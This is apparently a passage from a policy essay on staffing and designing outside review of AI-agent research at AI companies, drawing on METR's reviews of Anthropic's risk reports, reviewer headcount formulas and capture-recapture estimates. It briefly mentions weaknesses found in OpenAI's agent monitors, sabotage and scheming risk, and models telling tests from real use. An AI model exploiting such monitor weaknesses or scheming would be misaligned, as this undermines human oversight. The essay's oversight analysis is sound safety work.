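A company can also recruit readers for published work instead of waiting for them. Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, runs events where researchers spend a day trying to reproduce published studies from their data and code. In one project, Brodeur and colleagues examined 110 papers from leading economics and political science journals that require authors to share their data. They could regenerate the results of more than 85% of the papers from the shared files, but they found coding errors in about a quarter of the papers, even though the papers had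 passed peer review and anyone could have checked the files.

Brodeur and colleagues (2025) then compared ways of checking in *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility in Quantitative Social Science*. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and the rest had ChatGPT do the checking with minimal guidance.

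Teams without AI and AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about equally often. Teams without AI succeeded more often than AI-led teams, by 57 percentage points. Teams without AI also found more major errors, averaging 0.7 more per team than AI-assisted teams and 1.1 more than AI-led teams.

The AI-led teams used models from 2024, which were far weaker than today's agents, so their poor results are out of date. Having an AI assistant did not help people find major errors and seems to have made them worse at it, perhaps because they spent time using the assistant or trusted its answers. A company that recruits outside readers should have some of them work without AI, at least until it has repeated the comparison with current models.

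Nobody knew how many errors the papers contained, so the experiment cannot give a detection rate. But it shows that small teams with the data and a day to work can find serious problems in papers that journals had accepted. A company could hold similar events before relying on a result, if it can release the data.

### What METR found at Anthropic

A developer often can't release the materials outsiders would need to check its research, which is the main argument for inviting selected outsiders. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. In May, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the evidence did not adequately support that claim.

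Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was how likely Opus 4.6 was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest option was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 40% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 0.1%. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write any percentage.

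Five of the 16 initially gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted only these five to clarify what they meant, which could have pushed the results towards lower risk. It then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic disclosed to METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected that AI could greatly speed up research without fully automating it, for example if people still chose the research directions while agents did everything else.

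METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, though it said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Its own tests of the model reassured it, as did the lack of reports of Opus 4.6 automating an important field of research. Some of that reassurance came from months of public use, which a group deciding whether to release the model would not have had.

The review caught two kinds of error. Only someone with access to the correspondence could have discovered the missing answer. But if Anthropic had published the questionnaire, almost any careful reader would have seen the problem with the 50% option. Publishing it would probably have had little downside for the company.

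Asking questions can also expose mistakes that don't appear in any document. In 2025, METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of a model sabotaging the company's work. METR says the process led to several revisions of both the report and the review. Its follow-up questions helped Anthropic notice an internal misunderstanding about whether its training methods could make models' written reasoning harder to monitor. METR still had to assume that Anthropic gave many of its answers in good faith.

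### A conclusion without most of its evidence

METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the work and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models themselves.

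This access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version of the August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean well short of a doubling.

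However, the public did not see most of METR's best evidence, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. METR could list what was missing, including estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

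This matters more because much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations. METR says its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, the public would only have needed to trust METR to report it honestly. As it is, people also have to trust its judgement on a question that divides specialists, and nobody else can try a different interpretation.

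In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Cotra, who works at METR, accepts that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but wants outsiders to be able to make their own scientific judgements. Published evidence would also let companies copy one another's safety methods and let people tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. If evaluators published only verdicts, a company could choose the most lenient evaluator and few people would notice.

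### How independent are invited evaluators?

In October 2026, Anthropic gave a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and should not own shares in the company they evaluate. It was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and had begun discussions with others.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too closely connected to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks that rules like those for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

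Some events during the November assessment support this criticism. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. One METR team member had received and turned down a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Bot Mutiny reports that METR also acknowledged it could lose future access by criticising redactions.

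METR has been open about how such relationships affect its work. It says in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. These are small concessions, but a reader of the finished report could not have noticed them if METR had not disclosed them. The pressure to make them resembles what employees face when their pay depends on the company.

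On the other hand, METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, and it took no payment for the November assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but let METR publish it without redactions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses the August report's section on misaligned models, based solely on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed this review too, but again made no redactions.

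These cases were fairly easy for both sides, because METR agreed in May and again in November that the risk of catastrophe was low. No one has yet seen what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use and Anthropic disagreed. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive details but not block a whole review. That would help the public learn of a disagreement, but would not stop the company from using the model.

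A government could force a company to show its evidence to someone the company had not chosen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the November assessment but thinks Congress should subpoena the full version. Members of Congress could not judge most of the evidence themselves, but they could appoint experts whose next assignment does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

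### Security, speed and bad criticism

Each outsider with confidential access might leak something or have their computer hacked. Suppose each has a 1% chance of causing a leak in a year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 3% with three outsiders and 63% with a hundred.

Attackers already target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers searched its systems for weaknesses and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes no sensitive information got out in either incident. It considered both near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

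Publication can help attackers too. *The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric and colleagues, 2014) found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before its disclosure, but detected attacks within a day of it. Security researchers therefore usually give developers time to fix a flaw before publishing it. The same practice would suit weaknesses in systems that monitor AI agents. According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research found several such weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week exercise, and OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems.

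Outside review is also slow, and open scrutiny has no deadline. METR officially began its May review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements after 19 days and finished both versions of the review after 52. The public learned on 5 November that METR thought the models Anthropic had almost four months earlier, on 15 July, might already have crossed an early warning threshold. A company could shorten the delay by having outside reviewers follow the work from the start, as embedded evaluators can.

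Open scrutiny also means answering critics who are wrong, which takes time. In January 2026, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped offering rewards for reports of security flaws in it. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he writes that fewer than one in twenty reports in 2025 described a real flaw, and he blames much of the drop in that share on people submitting AI-written reports. If a safety report drew 500 objections and each took half an hour to assess, one reviewer working full time would need more than six weeks for all of them.

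The reviewers could give priority to objections that come with something they can run, such as a script that reproduces the error. Castryck and Decru's attack on SIKE would have met this criterion, but Simpson's correct objection to Voevodsky's theorem would not have. So the group should also read a random sample of the other objections and set aside time for any that would overturn the whole safety assessment if correct.

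### Which claims can a company publish?

Anthropic gives two reasons for withholding information: it could help malicious actors, or it is commercially sensitive, as details of computing power and training are. A third reason applies to alignment research. If a company publishes its test questions, later models may be trained on them and learn to pass the test without becoming safer.

These reasons apply to particular pieces of evidence more often than to a whole claim. The table shows how a company could divide some typical pieces of evidence.

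| Claim | What everyone could see | What only selected outsiders should see |
|---|---|---|
| A method makes small open models less sycophantic | The code, data and all attempts, including failures | Usually nothing |
| A theorem about a monitoring method holds | The statement and a machine-checkable proof | Usually nothing |
| Staff think a model cannot replace a junior researcher | The questions, the anonymous answers and any follow-up procedure | Correspondence that would identify staff |
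| A monitor catches agents that misbehave | The test design and the detection rate | Weaknesses that the company has not fixed |
| AI has doubled the pace of research | The method of estimation and the range of results | Training details, computing budgets and forecasts |
| The next model is not scheming | The argument, its assumptions and summaries of the results | Unused test questions and full transcripts |

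Much of the research by Chen and colleagues belongs in the first row, because they used small open models that other people can download. A company has little excuse for keeping such work secret. It should also publish the failed attempts, because readers need them to see whether agents kept only the luckiest of many training runs.

The last row is the most important for a review group. In the example of ten sound studies that all depend on one assumption, the company could publish the assumption, such as "the model cannot tell this kind of test from real use", without revealing anything about how it trains its models. A stranger might know why the assumption is false. Selected outsiders would be better able to find a result the company had left out or miscounted, because they can compare the summary with the records.

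The company could publish some of the confidential evidence later. When it publishes an assessment, it could include a cryptographic hash of the redacted material, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the files. Once the material had lost its commercial value, perhaps after a year or two, the company would publish it, and anyone could use the hash to check that it was the original. That would be too late to stop a bad release, but other researchers could find out whether the evaluators had interpreted the evidence well, and the company could use the results when deciding whom to invite next.

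## How large and how varied would the group need to be?

Outside evaluators and public readers can take over some of the checking, but the company still has to decide how many reviewers to appoint. If reading reports is their main job, it needs

N = V × s × h × k / H

people. V is the number of reports that agents write each week, and s is the share that people check. One check takes h hours, k people check each report independently, and each reviewer has H hours a week for checking.

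Suppose agents write 1,000 reports a week and people check 5% of them. Three reviewers check each of these 50 reports, each spending eight hours on it, so the checks take 50 × 8 × 3 = 1,200 hours a week. If each reviewer has 20 hours a week, the group needs 60 reviewers. Checking every report would take 1,200 reviewers.

These inputs are illustrative. Eight hours is the median time spent on The Unjournal's detailed evaluations. A thousand reports a week is not extreme, since agents in Anthropic's August experiment made about 1,600 attempts and had to describe each method in a short paper. Twenty hours of reviewing a week leaves reviewers half their working time for meetings, keeping up with the field and some research of their own.

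### Which inputs matter most?

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Change that shrinks the group | Change that enlarges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports per week (V) | 1,000 | 100: 6 people | 10,000: 600 people |
| Share checked by people (s) | 5% | 1%: 12 people | 100%: 1,200 people |
| Hours per check (h) | 8 | 4: 30 people | 32: 240 people |
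| Reviewers per report (k) | 3 | 1: 20 people | 5: 100 people |
| Review hours per person (H) | 20 | 30: 40 people | 10: 120 people |

Doubling V, s, h or k doubles the size of the group needed, and doubling H halves it. The volume of reports (V) and the share checked (s) matter most because they could plausibly vary a hundredfold, while the other three vary by a factor of eight at most.

Whether the group must grow with the number of reports depends on what the company wants to learn. The company can estimate the general quality of the research from a random sample of 300 reports, about as accurately if the agents wrote a million reports as if they wrote 10,000. Checking that sample would take six weeks at 50 reports a week. But to have a given chance of finding a single decisive error, people must check a fixed share of the reports, so the group has to grow with the volume.

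AI assistance could shorten each check, but it can also make people worse at checking. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes a study by Google DeepMind's alignment researchers of how AI helps people verify facts. AI-generated evidence helped a lot, but details such as the AI's reasoning and confidence could make people trust the AI too much and become less accurate.

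Three reviewers per report may also be the wrong choice for a random sample. If each reviewer notices 30% of errors independently, three together notice 66%, so a group that checks 5% of reports this way finds 3.3% of all errors. With one reviewer per report, the same 60 people could check 15% of reports and find 4.5%. Extra reviewers make more sense for reports that the company already knows are important. The group's 1,200 hours are enough for 150 reviews a week, which could be five reviews for each of the ten most important reports and one for each of 100 others.

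### Specialists, outsiders and disputes

By the formula, a company whose agents write 100 reports a week needs only six reviewers, but six people would struggle to cover all of alignment research. Shah and Farquhar describe their team's work under seven headings, including interpretability, monitoring agents, alignment tests, risk assessment and the theory of what experiments can reveal about an agent's goals. Someone who designs alignment tests may not be able to find a mistake in a proof about agents. Adding statistics and computer security makes nine areas. The group needs two or three people in each area so that it can still cover them all if someone leaves, which means 18 to 27 members. If everyone masters two areas, 9 to 14 members are enough, but each has more to keep up with.

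Keeping up takes time because the methods change. In August 2024, DeepMind's interpretability researchers were concentrating on sparse autoencoders, which are meant to split a network's internal activity into features that people can understand. The researchers then tried using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks, got mostly negative results and moved most of their effort to other topics. A reviewer who specialized in sparse autoencoders would have had to learn a lot within two years.

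Some reviewers should come from outside the company, since employees may share its assumptions and its financial interests. If one of the three people who check each report is an outsider, outsiders have to supply 400 of the 1,200 weekly hours. Twenty people working 20 hours a week could supply them. If the outsiders are university researchers who can spare only four hours a week, the company needs 100 of them, and each may need access to confidential material.

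Reviewers will also disagree. Suppose they dispute ten of the 50 reports each week, and each dispute takes all three reviewers another four hours. That adds 120 hours a week, which means hiring six more people or taking two hours a week from everyone's other work. Disputes about an overall safety assessment would take much longer, and most would probably come just before a release, when reports are also likely to pile up. A group that can only just handle an average week will then have to delay the release or rush its reviews.

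### Estimating the errors nobody found

A company can use capture-recapture to judge whether it has enough reviewers per report. The method uses the overlap between two reviewers' lists of errors to estimate how many errors remain. Biologists originally proposed it for counting animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count the marked animals in a second catch. According to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, people began using it for software inspections in 1992.

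Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors in a set of reports and another finds 10, with six errors on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's 12 errors, so probably finds about half of all errors. Since the second reviewer found 10, the estimated total is 20. In general, with n₁ and n₂ errors on the two lists and m on both, the estimate is

total = n₁ × n₂ / m

Together, the reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors out of an estimated 20, so about four remain. *Evaluating capture-recapture models with two inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 2001) explains that such an estimate can help decide whether to inspect a document again. The two reviewers here found about 80% of the errors, so if the company wants to find 90%, it should assign a third reviewer.

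With so few errors, the estimate is very rough. If the lists shared five errors instead of six, the estimated number remaining would be seven, and if they shared seven, it would be two. Wohlin, Petersson and colleagues warn in *Defect content estimation for two reviewers* (2001) that reliable estimates are difficult or even impossible with few reviewers. The company can get a steadier figure by combining many reports. With ten times as many errors in the same proportions, it would estimate that 40 remain, with a standard error of about 11.

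Errors that neither reviewer can see appear on neither list, so shared blind spots make the estimate too low. If ten such errors were added to the example, the reviewers would still estimate that four remain, when the true number is 14. Errors that are hard for both reviewers to see also lower the estimate. If each of two reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing each of 50 errors and a 10% chance of noticing each of another 50, each will find about 30, with 13 in common. The formula gives a total of 69 instead of 100. The reviewers have found 47 errors and would conclude that 22 remain, but the true number is 53.

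Reviewers who look for different things make the estimate too high. The alignment expert and the security researcher in the earlier example would find 40 and 20 of the 100 errors, with only four in common, so the formula would give a total of 200. Overestimating is safer than underestimating, but a company that used this estimate to compare pairs of reviewers would think the varied pair was missing far more errors than it is. The company should compare reviewers who do similar checks, and use planted errors to look for blind spots.

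The method also requires the reviewers to agree on what counts as an error, and on whether two differently worded objections describe the same error. Agreement is easier for code than for an argument about what an honesty test implies. Even for software, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) noted that few studies had compared the estimates with the number of defects that remained.

### How many alignment researchers are there?

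*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time-equivalent technical researchers at 67 active organisations, plus 500 people in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These numbers are intuitive guesses based on each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and publications. The figure of 300 technical researchers that people quoted in 2023 came from the same author's 2022 estimate and is out of date.

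| Organisation | Technical AI safety staff in the 2025 count |
|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| Anthropic | 40 |
| METR | 31 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
| Apollo Research | 19 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Redwood Research | 10 |

The count also includes ten people at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but as governance staff.

The figures for companies are probably too low, because the author counted only teams that seemed to work on safety full time. One reader thought DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept going up, and suggested the 2025 total might be too low by 50% to 100%. But the 600 include some staff of training programmes and AI security companies, who may do little alignment research.

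Newer figures are higher but define safety work differently. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) writes that the people focused on making AI safe might all fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their employees. Mentat says about 200 of them work at OpenAI, more than ten times the 2025 count, but notes that the tally doesn't define a safety role. It may include people who moderate content or write policy. Mentat also cites reports that xAI has only two or three safety staff, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there.

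The UK's AI Security Institute has also grown. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, May 2026) reported roughly 100 employees, while the institute lists more than 100 technical staff. Either figure would make it larger than any one company's team in the 2025 count, though its staff also study risks other than misalignment, such as hacking.

The 2025 analysis estimates that technical safety staff have grown by 21% a year. At that rate, there would be about 730 by late 2026, or 1,100 to 1,450 if the reader is right about the undercount. Fortune (2026) reports similar annual growth of 23% in research and engineering hiring across the AI sector since 2022, but OpenAI's research and engineering staff have grown by about 97% a year.

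Agents' output may grow much faster than either. Lermen expects the number of agents to double every seven months. If their output grew at the same rate, it would more than triple in a year. A review group that started by checking 5% of reports, grew by 21% a year and spent the same time on each report could check only 1.8% after one year and 0.7% after two.

The supply is also uneven across specialties. In the 2025 count, organisations that work mainly on interpretability have about 120 people (including everyone at Anthropic), and those that mainly test models have 100. Organisations that specialise in AI control (keeping AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned) have 11. The large companies employ more control researchers, but the count lists them under other headings. If five companies each wanted three independent control specialists, the control organisations could not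 supply all 15.

### How many could be senior reviewers?

Nobody seems to have counted the people who could judge other researchers' work across a whole area, so any figure must be inferred. Anyone with about four years' experience in the field now must have been in it by 2022, when it had about 300 people. If a tenth have left each year, about 200 remain. Allowing for the possible undercount raises the estimate to 300 to 400.

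Experience doesn't guarantee good judgement. In the 49 studies that Cooke and colleagues collected, only about a quarter of the experts had acceptable calibration scores. If the same share of experienced alignment researchers passed a selection test, there would be 50 to 100 suitable reviewers. This estimate is rough, because those experts worked in other fields and calibration is only part of what a reviewer needs. If each of the 67 organisations has one or two people who could do the job, the total is similar, at about 70 to 130.

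A reasonable guess is therefore 50 to 200 people worldwide, but one company could recruit only some of them. Many lead teams or work for competitors, and some would rather do research than check it. Those at METR or the AI Security Institute are more useful as outsiders than as employees. To supply one company with 20 outside reviewers, METR would have needed about two-thirds of its technical staff in the 2025 count.

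Statisticians and security researchers ease the shortage, because they can have decades of experience without having worked on alignment. Academic groups can help too. Shah and Farquhar's team has advised more than 70 pieces of outside research in two years, so it knows many outside researchers' work well. But outsiders a company recruited this way might have learned to think like its staff.

### Group sizes for the three versions

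Reading all 1,000 reports in full would take 1,200 people, more than the 730 or so who probably work on technical AI safety. Reading every report that affects a safety decision is possible only if there are few of them. If there are 20 a week, and three people each spend eight hours reading each one, the company needs 24 reviewers. If the reviewers also rerun the analyses and read the code, and each check therefore takes 32 hours, the company needs 96. Both figures depend on someone correctly identifying the 20 reports.

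Sampling takes 60 people with the illustrative inputs, or 66 with time for disputes. If all of them had to be senior alignment researchers, one company would need at least a third of the plausible supply, and three companies would need 180 people. But each report could have one senior reviewer and two less experienced colleagues who do more routine checks, such as rerunning the code and counting the agents' attempts. A company would then need about 20 senior reviewers and 40 others. Three companies could probably find 60 senior reviewers between them, though this would be hard if the true supply is near the bottom of the range. The reviewers would also have half as much time for their own research.

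The formula is little help for steering, because the group reads few individual reports. The number of specialties matters more, and covering nine areas with two or three people each again takes 18 to 27. They could advise a smaller panel that makes the final judgement. The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies in six areas of safety, including their strategies for preventing an existential catastrophe. The experts received evidence that the institute had gathered and gave written reasons for their grades. This shows that seven people can produce such a judgement, but not how accurate it is, because nobody has correct grades for companies' practices to compare theirs with. The institute published only the panel's average grades. A company using such a panel should see each expert's estimate, because an average of 10% could mean that everyone thinks a model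 is probably safe or that one expert is almost certain it is scheming.

A much larger final panel would hardly be more accurate if the experts' errors are correlated. The company would gain more by replacing one member with someone who has good reasons to doubt what the others believe.
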